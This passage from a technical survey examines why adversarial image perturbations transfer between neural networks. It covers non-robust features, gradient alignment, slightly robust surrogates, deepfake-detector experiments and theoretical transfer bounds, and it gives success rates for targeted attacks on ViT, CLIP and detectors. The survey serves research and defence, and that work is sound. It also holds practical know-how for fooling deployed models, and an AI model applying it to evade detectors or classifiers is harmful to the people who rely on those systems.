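With a perturbation budget of 8, Nakkiran's attack made the network used to create the images return the chosen label for 98.6% of them, but a newly trained ResNet-18 did so for only 0.8%. An ordinary iterative attack succeeded on the ResNet-18 for 52.1% of images. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment, training on his attack's images gave 2.5% accuracy on real images, compared with 23.7% for the ordinary attack's images.

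He also constructed an example in which fragility had nothing to do with non-robust features. He trained a ResNet-18 to tell nearly all-black images from nearly all-white ones, with 10% of the training labels wrong. A simple linear classifier can solve this task and withstand huge changes to the images. The ResNet-18 memorised the wrong labels, and its answer on almost every test image could be flipped by a change of 0.01, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1.

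In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the MIT team replied that it had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. It added that Nakkiran's images did not transfer and that a new network trained on them learned nothing, as its account predicts. The reply seems right, but Nakkiran's result implies that a network also has many weaknesses that other networks don't share, and that a plain gradient attack finds a mixture of both kinds. This fits the Tsinghua team's idea that iterative attacks overfit to the surrogate.

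Eric Wallace also objected that the new network might just be copying the old one. He showed that networks can learn even from ordinary images that another model has mislabelled. The MIT team replied that the new network can't be copying weights, because the result holds across architectures, and that if it copies the features the old network used, that is what they had hypothesized. The reply is fair, but it accepts that the new network may be getting those features from the old one. The experiment shows that the changes contain patterns that one trained network found useful and another can learn, but it doesn't show that every network would find them by itself.

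*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tested this across supervised learning and three methods that learn without labels: contrastive learning, masked-image modelling and diffusion models. Non-robust features that helped a network trained in one way were of little use to networks trained in another, and attacks transferred poorly between them. The MIT team had allowed for this, saying that some features might be learnable only by certain architectures. A weakness may come from the data, but how a network learns affects whether it acquires that weakness.

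### Gradient size, alignment and variability

Shared features would explain transfer at the level of what networks learn. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, looked instead at the gradients that an attack uses. Let $g$ be the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the image and $\hat g$ the surrogate's. An attacker with an L2 budget of $\epsilon$ moves the image along $\hat g$. If the target's loss is roughly linear over that distance, it rises by

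$$\epsilon\,\frac{\hat g^\top g}{\|\hat g\|_2} = \epsilon\,\|g\|_2\,\cos(\hat g, g)$$

If the attack used the target's own gradient, the loss would rise by $\epsilon\|g\|_2$. Transfer therefore depends on how steep the target's loss is and on how well the surrogate's gradient aligns with the target's.

This helps to explain how attacks can transfer between networks whose gradients are almost at right angles, as Liu and colleagues had found. Suppose an attacker with full access to the target needs a root-mean-square change of 0.5 brightness levels to fool it. If the cosine between the two networks' gradients is 0.05, a transfer attacker needs 20 times as much, or 10 levels, which is still within the usual budget of 16. The linear approximation is crude over such distances, but it shows that weak alignment can be enough when the target is fragile.

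The third factor is how much retraining the surrogate on a different sample of the same kind of data would change its loss. A complex surrogate can have a bumpy loss surface whose peaks depend on the training sample, so an attack that climbs one of them may fail even on the same kind of classifier trained on other data. A simpler surrogate has a smoother surface, so its peaks are more likely to appear in other models' loss surfaces too.

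Demontis and colleagues tested the three factors on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, using classifiers from logistic regression to convolutional networks and varying the complexity of each. Targets with larger gradients were easier to fool, and attacks transferred better when the surrogate's gradients were more closely aligned with the target's. Less complex models usually made better surrogates.

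These measurements describe how transfer happens but do not explain why two networks' gradients align. Shared features are one possible explanation. The experiments also used two-class problems and mostly small models, so they are weak evidence about the size of each effect in ImageNet networks.

Later work changed the surrogate directly. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) used surrogates that had not finished training and beat an enhanced version of MI-FGSM by seven to ten percentage points. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) adjusted a surrogate to agree more closely with another model. The surrogate's gradients shrank, and the loss was flatter around the examples made on it, although the attack did not search for flat regions. This is better evidence than a correlation between models, but alignment changes both the surrogate's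 smoothness and what it has learned, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects.

### Slightly robust surrogates

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, used the same attack with ResNet-50 surrogates that differed only in how they were trained. One had ordinary training, and the others had adversarial training against changes of different L2 sizes. The smallest sizes were tiny. On a brightness scale of 0 to 1, a change of size 0.1 spread over a whole image is less than a tenth of one of the usual 255 brightness levels per value.

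Targeted examples were made from 1,000 ImageNet images in 300 steps, with pixel values changed by at most 16. The attack combined momentum, input diversity and the blurred gradient with a loss that directly raises the chosen label's logit. The table shows how often other networks returned that label.

| Target | Ordinary surrogate | Trained against changes of size 0.1 | Trained against changes of size 1 |
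|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| Inception v3 | 43.6% | 73.1% | 55.0% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

CLIP is a transformer-based model trained to match pictures with written descriptions, so it differs from the surrogate in both architecture and training objective. Attack images made with the ordinary ResNet-50 almost never caused CLIP to output the chosen label.

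For the convolutional targets, success peaked at a size of about 0.1 and then fell. Springer and colleagues suggest that a very robust surrogate ignores many of the non-robust features that ordinary targets use, so the attack doesn't change them. Examples made on ordinary surrogates hardly transferred to adversarially trained targets, where success rose substantially with the surrogate's robustness.

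The result is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the feature account, in which robust and non-robust features are separate. If ordinary networks are fragile because of their non-robust features, a surrogate that relies less on those features should be less useful for attacking them. A companion paper, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), argues that the two kinds of feature are entangled, and that non-robust features pick up the same underlying patterns as robust ones. If so, a slightly robust network would rely on patterns that many ordinary networks also use in some form.

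*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) offers an explanation closer to that of Demontis and colleagues. Adversarial training makes the surrogate's loss smoother, which helps transfer, but too much of it makes the surrogate's gradients less like those of ordinary networks. A little adversarial training provides most of the smoothness while reducing that similarity only slightly. Surrogates can also be made smooth by penalising large input gradients and by favouring weights that can change slightly with little effect on the loss. In the paper's experiments, a plain iterative attack on such a surrogate beat momentum, with or without input diversity, on an ordinary one. So at least some of the benefit comes from smoothness and doesn't require adversarial training. An attacker who can choose or train a surrogate may therefore gain more from doing so than from adding momentum.

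*Everywhere Attack* (2025) used ResNets adversarially trained against even smaller changes. With an existing targeted attack, images crafted on a ResNet-18 made Swin, a transformer, return the chosen label 13.1% of the time, and images crafted on a ResNet-50 did so 23.2% of the time. The paper's own method raised these rates to 25.7% and 41.6%.

### Whether fooled networks make the same mistake

A non-targeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer, so success against two networks doesn't show that they share a particular weakness. One may call a pug a bulldog while the other calls it a cushion. A targeted success is stronger evidence, and Springer and colleagues treat it as a sign that the two networks rely on similar information and use it in the same way.

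Networks that differ only in their random starting weights often pass this test. Nakkiran's ordinary attack made a newly trained ResNet-18 return the chosen label 52.1% of the time, and 82.5% under a large L2 budget. The rates fall as the networks become less similar, from 77.9% for DenseNet-121 to 0.4% for CLIP in the first column of the table above.

Two networks can share a weakness even when the attack success rate is low. With the same ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, changing only the loss function raised the targeted success rate on VGG-16 from 9.6% to 40.0%, so the weaker attack had failed to exploit something the two networks shared. The low rate on CLIP may likewise understate how much it has in common with an ordinary ResNet-50, and the results with slightly robust surrogates suggest that there is some overlap.

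In a test with recent networks, an attack's ability to cause some error transferred much better than its ability to produce a chosen label. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, ran OPS, the strongest non-targeted attack in the benchmark described earlier, on an ordinary ResNet-50 with a budget of 16. The non-targeted version fooled Swin on 67.2% of images and ViT on 65.0%. The targeted version produced the chosen label on 4.4% and 10.6%, respectively.

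Targeted tests probably understate agreement too, because they usually assign a label at random, while a non-targeted attack tends to push an image towards a class it already resembles. Two networks might often reach the same wrong answer under a non-targeted attack without sharing any unusual weakness, as two people might both mistake a wolf for a husky. A fair test would compare how often networks agree on adversarial mistakes with how often they agree on ordinary ones. The "jigsaw puzzle" attack from the 2018 contest is a clearer case of agreement, but its patterns resembled real jigsaw pieces, so the networks may have shared a sensible feature.

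### Varying architecture, pretraining and data separately

The most carefully controlled experiment so far concerns deepfake detectors, which classify a face image as real or manipulated. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 detectors, one for every combination of:

- six architectures, three convolutional and three transformers
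- pretraining on either ImageNet or face recognition
- five sets of manipulated images for the final training, covering four kinds of manipulation and their union

They attacked 2,000 fake images on every detector with a budget of 8 and tested the results on all the others, which gives 3,540 surrogate-target pairs per attack. They compared pairs that shared one property with pairs that didn't, matching them on the remaining properties.

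The experiment used two attacks, AutoAttack and CW-EOT. AutoAttack is a standard bundle of attacks for testing defences. CW-EOT combines a version of the Carlini and Wagner attack with expectation over transformation, using rotated, shifted, rescaled and noisy copies of the image. The table gives the increase in success rate, in percentage points, when surrogate and target shared each property.

| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
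|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Type of pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Manipulated images used in training | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad family only (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All eight increases were statistically significant. No single property explains transfer, and which one matters most depends on the attack. AutoAttack transferred mainly between detectors with the same architecture. CW-EOT transferred better overall, with an average success rate of 19.5% against AutoAttack's 7.2%, and its transfer depended more on the detectors' training data. This fits the reasoning behind input diversity and its successors, if the weaknesses that survive averaging over altered copies of an input come mostly from the training data.

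Some of the 22-point architecture effect may come from inherited weights rather than from the architecture. In 40 of the 90 matched comparisons behind that row, the two detectors had the same architecture and the same pretraining, so they probably started their final training from identical weights. The published average doesn't separate these comparisons from the other 50.

Overlap in training data doesn't guarantee transfer either. Attacks transferred fairly well between detectors trained on all four kinds of manipulation and those trained on face swapping, re-enactment or wholly synthetic faces (24% to 34% under CW-EOT). The rates were only 13% to 14% with detectors trained on edited faces, although the data overlapped in the same way.

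Mamede and colleagues also computed how often at least one of many transferred images would fool a target. The rate averaged 64.5% even after they excluded surrogates that shared the target's architecture or its full set of manipulated images. This is far above the average for a single surrogate, but it is an upper limit because it counts a success if any of 60 to 80 versions of an image works, and an attacker could find out which ones work only by trying them on the target. The exclusions also still allowed surrogates with the target's type of pretraining, the factor that mattered most for CW-EOT.

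The detectors were not very good on unfamiliar material, and a two-way choice leaves only one possible mistake, so the percentages may not carry over to ImageNet classifiers with 1,000 labels. The team also trained each combination only once, so the results may partly reflect random initial weights. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) made two surrogates with the same algorithm, architecture and training data but different random weights, and checked how often an example's success depended on which one had produced it. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) summarises their work as showing that it is nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular example will fool an unseen model. The causes measured with 60 detectors are tendencies across many pairs and are of little use for predicting any one attack.

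### Convolutional networks and transformers

In the ImageNet benchmarks, attacks made on convolutional networks do much worse on transformers. This gap may come partly from differences in pretraining and data rather than from the architectures. The detector experiment found a much smaller effect, 4 to 7 points, when the two families had the same pretraining and data.

One likely reason for the discrepancy is that ImageNet transformers differ from older convolutional networks in training as well as architecture. The transformers are newer, and their developers usually trained them on more heavily altered images. Such training also made the newer ResNet weights harder to fool.

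Wang, Zheng and colleagues compared recent networks, including ConvNeXt, a convolutional network whose design and training borrow from transformers. Plain iterative attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50, with a perturbation budget of 16, fooled ConvNeXt on 8.8% of images, compared with 6.8% for the transformer Swin and 3.0% for the transformer ViT. So the use of convolution in both ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt gave the attacker little help. Network family still seems to matter somewhat, since all seven attacks they ran from the ResNet-50 fooled ConvNeXt more often than either transformer.

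Some researchers point to the parts of an image that each network relies on. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* (2025) shows a picture of a snake that ResNet-18 and Swin label identically, although ResNet-18 relies on the belly and Swin on the head and tail. The Tsinghua group made a similar argument about defended networks, and both arguments are limited because they rely on only a few example heat maps.

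### Whether defended networks share a weakness of their own

Adversarial training is another way to change what a network relies on while keeping its architecture fixed. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one with a budget of 4, using only images that every model in the comparison labelled correctly. Plain iterative examples made on the ordinary network fooled the robust one 0.4% of the time, and examples made on the robust network fooled the ordinary one 5.6% of the time. None of the seven attacks fooled the other network more than 6.4% of the time in either direction.

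They conclude that a common architecture isn't enough for transfer. The results support this but don't show that architecture is irrelevant. The robust network was hard to fool even when attacks used its own weights (32.2%), and the 5.6% transfer rate is about double the average from the ordinary ResNet-50 to ordinary networks of other designs under the same budget (2.8%).

The same team argues that defended networks share weaknesses with one another. Plain iterative examples transferred between four adversarially trained networks of different architectures only 5.8% of the time on average, and specialised transfer methods added almost nothing, with OPS averaging 5.9%. Because these networks resist most attacks, a better measure is the transfer rate divided by the target's own white-box rate, which was between 10% and 32%. When an ordinary ResNet-50 attacked ordinary networks of other designs,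 whose white-box rate is near 100%, the ratio was only about 1% to 4%. This is reasonable evidence that robust networks resemble each other more than ordinary ones do, though four networks are a small sample.

Their most alarming result concerns purifiers, programs that clean an image before a classifier sees it. Examples made through one purifier beat eight others 80.4% of the time with a budget of 4. But all of those systems used the same ordinary ResNet-50 as the classifier, and the attacker had its weights. The experiment shows that changing the purifier does little to protect a known classifier, though it isn't evidence that different classifiers share a weakness.

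The budget complicates the comparison between robust and ordinary networks. With a budget of 16, plain examples made on an adversarially trained Swin fooled four ordinary networks 78.5% of the time, far more often than examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50. Wang, Zheng and colleagues suspect that changes this large simply damage the picture. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also found that examples made on adversarially trained networks transfer better within and between architectures, with the one exception of attacks from one ViT to another. It attributes the improvement to a fundamental effect of adversarial training on what networks learn.

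Damage to the images can't be the whole explanation. Attacks built on Springer and colleagues' surrogates made ViT return one chosen label out of 1,000 for a third of the images, which generic damage wouldn't do. But more robust surrogates weren't always better. Success on convolutional networks fell again as robustness increased, and on DenseNet-121 the more robust surrogate did worse than the ordinary one. The non-targeted rates at a budget of 16 probably reflect both shared features and visible damage, in proportions these experiments don't measure.

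## Theory of when attacks must transfer and when they need not

The experiments so far show that networks often share weaknesses, but they can't show whether accurate networks must. If they must, a network can resist transferred images only by resisting direct attacks as well. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues stated this pessimistic hypothesis informally, proved a version of it under narrow conditions, and built a case in which it fails.

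### How many directions fool a network

FGSM finds one direction in which to change an image. Tramèr and colleagues asked how many mutually perpendicular directions would also work. Suppose the loss must rise by $\gamma$ before the network errs, the change may have L2 length $\epsilon$, and the loss is linear over that distance with gradient $g$. A direction then works if its cosine with $g$ is at least $\alpha = \gamma/(\epsilon\|g\|_2)$. The squared cosines between $g$ and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most $1/\alpha^2$ of them can reach $\alpha$. An attacker can achieve that number by choosing axes that share the gradient equally. In $D$ dimensions, the maximum is

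$$k = \min\left\{\left\lfloor \frac{\epsilon^2\|g\|_2^2}{\gamma^2} \right\rfloor,\; D\right\}$$

An attacker with twice the minimum budget has four such directions, and one with ten times the minimum has a hundred. (The paper's prose reverses the roles of $\epsilon$ and $\gamma$, evidently a slip.)

"The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples" measured how many attack directions two networks share, using MNIST digits and an L2 budget of 5, a root-mean-square change of about 18% of the brightness range. With two fully connected networks, an average of 44 directions per image fooled the surrogate, and 25 of these also fooled the target. Random mixtures of the directions, scaled to the same length, fooled the target 89% of the time. With two convolutional networks, only 15 directions fooled the surrogate and about two transferred, although random mixtures still fooled the target 63% of the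 time. The paper's headline figure of 25 shared dimensions therefore comes from the simpler networks.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that larger adversarial subspaces are more likely to intersect. But two randomly placed 44-dimensional subspaces of the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images would meet only at the origin, so size alone can't explain the overlap, and the networks must have learned related boundaries.

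*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) measured the distance to a network's decision boundary along successive perpendicular axes. The distance rose smoothly from axis to axis, with most of the growth in the first few dimensions. This suggests that a network's fragility extends well beyond a single direction, but the paper measured networks individually and did not examine what they share.

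### How close the boundaries lie

Tramèr and colleagues directly compared the decision boundaries of a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network. They moved each test image in a straight line until one model changed its prediction, then measured the distance along that line between this boundary and a second model's. The lines ran towards an adversarial example, the nearest image of another class, or a random input. For most pairs of models, in all three directions, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to the first boundary.

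For two neural networks, the first network's boundary was on average 1.64 away in the adversarial direction, and the gap between the two networks' boundaries was 0.32. When the second network had adversarial training, the gap roughly doubled to 0.63. The total distance was still only 2.27, far less than the attack's budget of 5, so a typical attack overshoots both boundaries. These are averages, so they don't guarantee transfer for any one image, and the result depends heavily on the large budget. The support vector machine was an exception, with much larger gaps in the adversarial direction when it was the surrogate.

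### A guarantee for simple models, and a counterexample

The paper's main theorem concerns a change that doesn't depend on any model. With two classes, such as 3s and 7s, the attacker shifts every image along the line from its own class's average image towards the other's. Write the classifier as $f(x) = w^\top\phi(x) + b_0$, where $\phi$ turns the image into features. Let $\delta_\phi$ be half the difference between the two class averages in feature space, and let $\Delta$ be its cosine with the weights $w$. If the shift changes the features by $a\,\delta_\phi + b\,\delta_\phi^\perp$, where $\delta_\phi^\perp$ is a sideways component of the same length as $\delta_\phi$, the theorem requires two things:

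- $\Delta$ is much larger than the classifier's error rate.
- $\mathbb{E}(-ya) \ge 1 + \frac{1-\Delta}{\Delta}\,\mathbb{E}|b|$, where the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$.

The second condition requires that moving the image towards the other class also moves its features that way, without too much sideways motion. When both conditions hold, the shifted images fool the classifier with a probability above zero, which is a weak guarantee.

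In practice the shift did more than that. With an L2 size of 4, it cut accuracy from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic model and from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, all of which met the second condition. A convolutional network did not meet it, and its accuracy fell only from 99.9% to 76%. For this task, any accurate linear model and any accurate quadratic model must share some adversarial examples.

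For the counterexample, Tramèr and colleagues used the same digits but gave two central pixels opposite signs in every 3 and matching signs in every 7. A linear model can't use this clue, because neither pixel predicts the label by itself. A quadratic model can multiply the two pixels, and the sign of the product perfectly predicts the label. Both models were still easy to fool: ordinary gradient attacks worked on the linear model, and reversing the sign of the product worked on the quadratic one. (The paper describes flipping both pixels, which would leave the product unchanged, so the attack presumably flipped only one.) Neither attack transferred to the other model, although ordinary attacks had transferred between the two kinds of model more than 60% of the time on the unmodified digits.

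This disproves the general hypothesis, because two accurate models that take the same inputs can both be fragile without sharing a weakness. The example depends on a feature that one model cannot represent. Modern image networks can represent almost anything, so transfer between them depends on which features they learn to use in training. The counterexample is also little help to a defender whose attacker has several surrogates, because combining the two changes fooled both models.

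### Two linear classifiers

Suppose a surrogate and a target model take two-pixel inputs and have exactly linear losses, with gradients of length 1 at an angle $\theta$ to each other. By the formula from Demontis and colleagues, a step of length $\epsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient raises the target's loss by $\epsilon\cos\theta$. At 60 degrees, this is half the increase from a direct attack with the same step length.

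A sign step behaves differently. If the surrogate's gradient points 10 degrees above the horizontal, its entries are about (0.98, 0.17). Both are positive, so the sign step is $(\epsilon, \epsilon)$. The table gives the rise in the target's loss as a share of the rise from the same kind of step taken with the target's own gradient.

| Direction of the target's gradient | Angle $\theta$ | Step along the gradient | Sign step |
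|---|---|---|---|
| 80° above the horizontal | 70° | 34% | 100% |
| 10° below | 20° | 94% | 70% |
| 80° below | 90° | 0% | −70% |

In the first row, the gradients are far apart but have the same sign at both pixels, so the sign step loses nothing. In the second, they are close together but have different signs at the second pixel. In general, the share for a sign step is $1 - 2q$, where $q$ is the fraction of the target gradient's total absolute value on pixels where the two signs differ.

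With hundreds of thousands of pixels, this difference mostly disappears. If the two gradients' entries behave like correlated draws from a normal distribution, the sign step's share is also $\cos\theta$. The nearly right angles that researchers have measured between real networks' gradients therefore weaken both kinds of step about equally.

### Bounds from gradient similarity and smoothness

Real loss functions are curved, so the gradients at one image don't determine what happens at the edge of the perturbation budget. *TRS* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021) proves bounds that account for this curvature. It calls a network $\beta$-smooth if its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance the input moves. It also defines $\underline{S}$ and $\overline{S}$ as the lowest and highest cosine between two networks' gradients over all images and labels.

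Their lower bound for targeted attacks is easiest to read when both networks label clean images perfectly and the attack always succeeds on the surrogate $F$. For the target $G$ it then reduces to

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \;\ge\; \frac{c_G - c_F - \epsilon\sqrt{2-2\underline{S}}}{c_G+\epsilon}$$

with

$$c_F = \max_x \frac{\min_y \ell_F(x',y) - \ell_F(x,y_t) + \beta\epsilon^2/2}{\|\nabla_x \ell_F(x,y_t)\|_2}, \qquad c_G = \min_x \frac{\min_y \ell_G(x',y) - \ell_G(x,y_t) - \beta\epsilon^2/2}{\|\nabla_x \ell_G(x,y_t)\|_2}$$

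Here $\ell$ is the loss, $x'$ is the attacked image and $y_t$ is the chosen label. The bound rises with gradient similarity, which Yang and colleagues take as the main lesson.

The bound guarantees almost nothing. If the surrogate and target are the same network, transfer is certain and $\underline{S} = 1$. But $c_F$ is then the largest value of a quantity over all images and $c_G$ is the smallest value of almost the same quantity, so the numerator is zero or negative. The bound becomes useful only if the target is easier to fool on its hardest image than the surrogate is on its easiest. It is also insensitive to the cosine in the range that matters, since $\sqrt{2-2\underline{S}}$ falls only from 1.41 to 1.38 as the cosine rises from 0 to 0.05.

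The upper bound requires every gradient to have a length of at most $B$:

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \;\le\; \frac{\xi_F+\xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \epsilon B\Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+\overline{S}}{2}}\Big) - \beta\epsilon^2}$$

The $\xi$ terms are the networks' average losses on clean images, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss that either network gives the chosen label on a clean image. The bound applies only when the denominator is positive, so it covers only small perturbation budgets. The square root is the cosine of half the angle between the two networks' gradients, and it appears because the best single direction against both networks bisects that angle.

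This limits how much protection defenders can gain by making networks different. Even when two gradients are perpendicular, a single direction can have a cosine of 0.71 with both. Going from identical gradients to perpendicular ones reduces the factor in brackets only from 2 to 1.71. The same geometry helps an attacker who has several surrogates. With eight mutually perpendicular gradients of equal length, the average gradient has a cosine of 0.35 with each.

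### What the bounds imply for defence by diversity

Yang and colleagues conclude that diverse gradients do not reliably limit transfer unless the networks are also smooth. Two jagged decision boundaries can be perpendicular almost everywhere yet lie so close together that a change crossing one will usually cross the other. Their defence therefore trains several networks together, penalising the absolute cosine between the networks' gradients and the largest gradient found near each training image.

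On CIFAR-10, under a white-box iterative attack with a budget of about 2.6 brightness levels, the group kept 50.5% accuracy. Accuracy was 0.0% with the cosine penalty alone, and 15.7% with a gradient penalty applied only at the training images and not around them. Against images transferred from separate surrogates with a budget of about 15 levels, the full method kept over 25% accuracy, while the rival methods kept less than 6%.

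The 0.0% result is good evidence that making gradients perpendicular at the training images doesn't protect a group of networks. The full method's success is harder to attribute to diversity, because penalising large gradients also makes each individual network harder to fool. Yang and colleagues found that the smoothness penalty contributed slightly more than the similarity penalty.

Smoothness can also help an attacker, as the experiments with slightly robust surrogates showed. This is consistent with the lower and upper bounds. A smaller $\beta$ brings them closer together, so similarity at one point predicts transfer better, whether that similarity is high or low. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* found that similarity alone was a poor guide to transfer. Surrogates transferred best partway through training, but in many cases the similarity of their gradients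 to the target's didn't fall much afterwards.

Most convolutional networks violate the smoothness assumption because they use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. This divides the image space into regions in which the logits are exactly linear. The gradient jumps at the boundaries between regions, so no finite $\beta$ bounds its rate of change. Evidence from large networks suggests that they are not smooth on average either. In their paper on ensemble adversarial training, Tramèr and colleagues compared the changes that single-step and multi-step attacks make to the same image. The two would be nearly identical on a nearly linear loss. Their average cosine similarity was 0.13 on an ordinary Inception v3 and 0.02 on the version with one-step adversarial training.

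### The common weakness attack

The other body of theory concerns where on the loss surface an adversarial image should lie. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, derived the Tsinghua group's common weakness attack from a second-order expansion. For each network $i$ that the attacker hopes to fool, let $p_i$ be the maximum of its loss $J_i$ nearest to the image $x$. The gradient at a maximum is zero, so

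$$J_i(x) \approx J_i(p_i) - \tfrac12 (x-p_i)^\top H_i\,(x-p_i)$$

where $H_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $-J_i$ at $p_i$, known as the Hessian. (The paper minimises the negative loss, so its signs are reversed.) The subtracted term is how far the image falls short of the best possible attack on network $i$. Chen and colleagues assume that the sharpness of a network's maximum is uncorrelated with its distance from the image, and bound the average of the quadratic form:

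$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-p_i)^\top H_i\,(x-p_i)\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[\|H_i\|_F\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\|x-p_i\|_2^2\big]$$

$\|H_i\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $H_i$, a measure of sharpness. The attacker should therefore look for a point where the networks' maxima are flat and close by. In one dimension, a network with curvature 2 whose maximum is 1 unit away falls 1 short of that maximum. Cutting the curvature to a quarter or halving the distance reduces the shortfall to 0.25.

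The attack has a part for each factor. To favour flat regions, it first takes a small step that makes the attack worse, computes the gradient there and climbs from that point. To bring the maxima together, it visits the surrogates one at a time, taking a small step along each gradient after scaling it to length 1. It then adds the total displacement to a momentum term like MI-FGSM's.

The theory behind the second part has a problem. Chen and colleagues bound the average squared distance to the $n$ surrogates' maxima by

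$$-\frac{2M}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j<i} g_i^\top g_j$$

where $g_i$ is surrogate $i$'s gradient and $M$ depends on the inverses of the Hessians. They conclude that the attacker should make the gradients agree. But if the gradients do agree, this expression is negative, and an average squared distance can't be. The bound makes sense only where the gradients sum to zero, as they do at a maximum of the averaged loss. With two surrogates, the gradients there are exactly opposed unless both are zero. At such a point the bound just means that smaller gradients put each maximum closer, which doesn't support aligning them along the way.

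### Whether flatness causes transfer

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on 31 targets, using four ordinary ResNets and two adversarially trained networks as surrogates. Plots of the loss showed a flatter surface around their examples than around MI-FGSM's, and the surrogates' maxima lay closer together. The attack also did better than its rivals when they compared methods at different numbers of steps, which matters because each of its steps takes twice as much computation as one of MI-FGSM's.

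The flatness part of the attack consistently improved success. The gains from visiting surrogates one at a time were largest when a target resembled one of them, and reached nearly 30 points on the transformer ViT. Chen and colleagues explain that in an average, the four ResNets outweigh the one surrogate that resembles the target. This explanation concerns the balance between surrogates and doesn't require their maxima to be close. It may also help explain why the attack scored below plain averaging in the independent benchmark, where the surrogates were four ordinary convolutional networks.

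The argument from flatness also has a gap, because the $H_i$ in the expansion belong to the targets, while an attacker can only flatten the surrogates' surfaces. To connect the two, the paper cites evidence that flat minima help trained networks generalise. For the distances, it proves a result that assumes the surrogates are a random sample of all possible targets, with maxima normally distributed around a common centre, but real surrogates aren't such a sample.

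Flatness is also hard to separate from attack strength. Within one linear region of a ReLU network, the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero as the predicted probability of one label approaches 1. An attack that makes the surrogate more confidently wrong will therefore tend to end at a flatter point, whether or not flatness helps transfer. A convincing test would compare flat and sharp examples with the same surrogate loss and perturbation size, which Chen and colleagues' plots don't do.

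Benchmark results are mixed on whether flatness on the surrogate is the main cause of transfer. RAP, which climbs the loss at the worst nearby point, targets flatness about as directly as an attack can. In the tables by Wang and colleagues, it averaged 53.6% success, against 52.7% for variance tuning. RAP did much better on VGG-16 (87.8% against 70.8%) but worse on ViT (23.8% against 31.9%) and TSAIL's denoiser (26.5% against 47.5%). If flatness were the main cause, RAP's advantage should not be confined to networks that resemble the surrogate. But MEF, which also searches for flat maxima, scored well above both.

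The evidence for momentum itself is indirect, since the momentum paper didn't measure curvature. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* found that I-FGSM did nearly as well as MI-FGSM on surrogates with simpler loss surfaces. This suggests that momentum mostly compensates for bumps in the surrogate's loss surface, and helps less when there are few of them. That fits the original claim that momentum carries the attack past poor local maxima, but it doesn't show that the attack ends somewhere flat.

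### What convergence proofs cover

With a fixed step size, a momentum attack may not even reach a maximum of the surrogate's loss. Suppose the loss is $-(z-0.5)^2$, which peaks at 0.5, and the attack starts at 0 with a step of 1 and $\mu = 1$. MI-FGSM moves to 1, where the new gradient cancels the old one, so it stays there for a step. It then moves back to 0, stays there for a step, and repeats this cycle forever.

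Tao and colleagues blame the sign function, because it keeps a pixel's steps the same size even as its gradient approaches zero. Their replacement, AdaMI, divides each pixel's momentum by the square root of $v_{t+1} = \beta v_t + (1-\beta)\,g_{t+1}^2$, a running average of the pixel's squared gradients (here $\beta$ is a decay rate, not smoothness).

Their convergence proof covers convex problems. An attacker maximises the loss, so for the proof to apply, the loss must be concave, like a single dome. In a ReLU network, the loss is instead convex within each linear region, because cross-entropy is convex in the logits and the logits are linear in the image there. The loss can therefore have a strict peak only at a crease between regions or at the edge of the perturbation budget. This also undermines the expansion behind the common weakness attack, because the Hessian doesn't exist at a crease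 and the gradient at the edge is usually not zero. This objection doesn't apply to transformers, which use smoother functions, although their losses needn't be concave either.

The bowl shape gives some support to the sign step that Tao and colleagues criticise. A convex function on a box reaches its maximum at a corner, where every pixel has changed by the full budget, and sign steps that keep the same direction lead to a corner. The argument is exact only if the whole box lies within one linear region of the network, which is unlikely for a large network at a budget of 16.

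None of these results implies that two networks trained separately on the same photographs must share adversarial examples. The class-mean theorem comes closest because it starts from the data, but it requires a condition on the learned features that even a small convolutional network trained on digits did not meet. The gradient-similarity bounds take the similarity as given. A proof for ImageNet networks would have to show why training on the same data aligns their gradients, and by how much.

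## Tests on commercial vision and multimodal systems

This theory doesn't predict how a commercial product will behave, because the product's training data, its architecture and any resizing or compression of the image are secret. Researchers have therefore sent adversarial images to such products and recorded the answers. These tests show how often an attack worked on a given date, which matters to anyone relying on the product at the time. They can't show why the attack worked, because the researchers can't change one property of the target and hold the rest fixed. The tests may also be impossible to repeat, because a company can replace its model without telling anyone. A second team that measures a lower success rate then can't know whether the first team made a mistake or the product changed.

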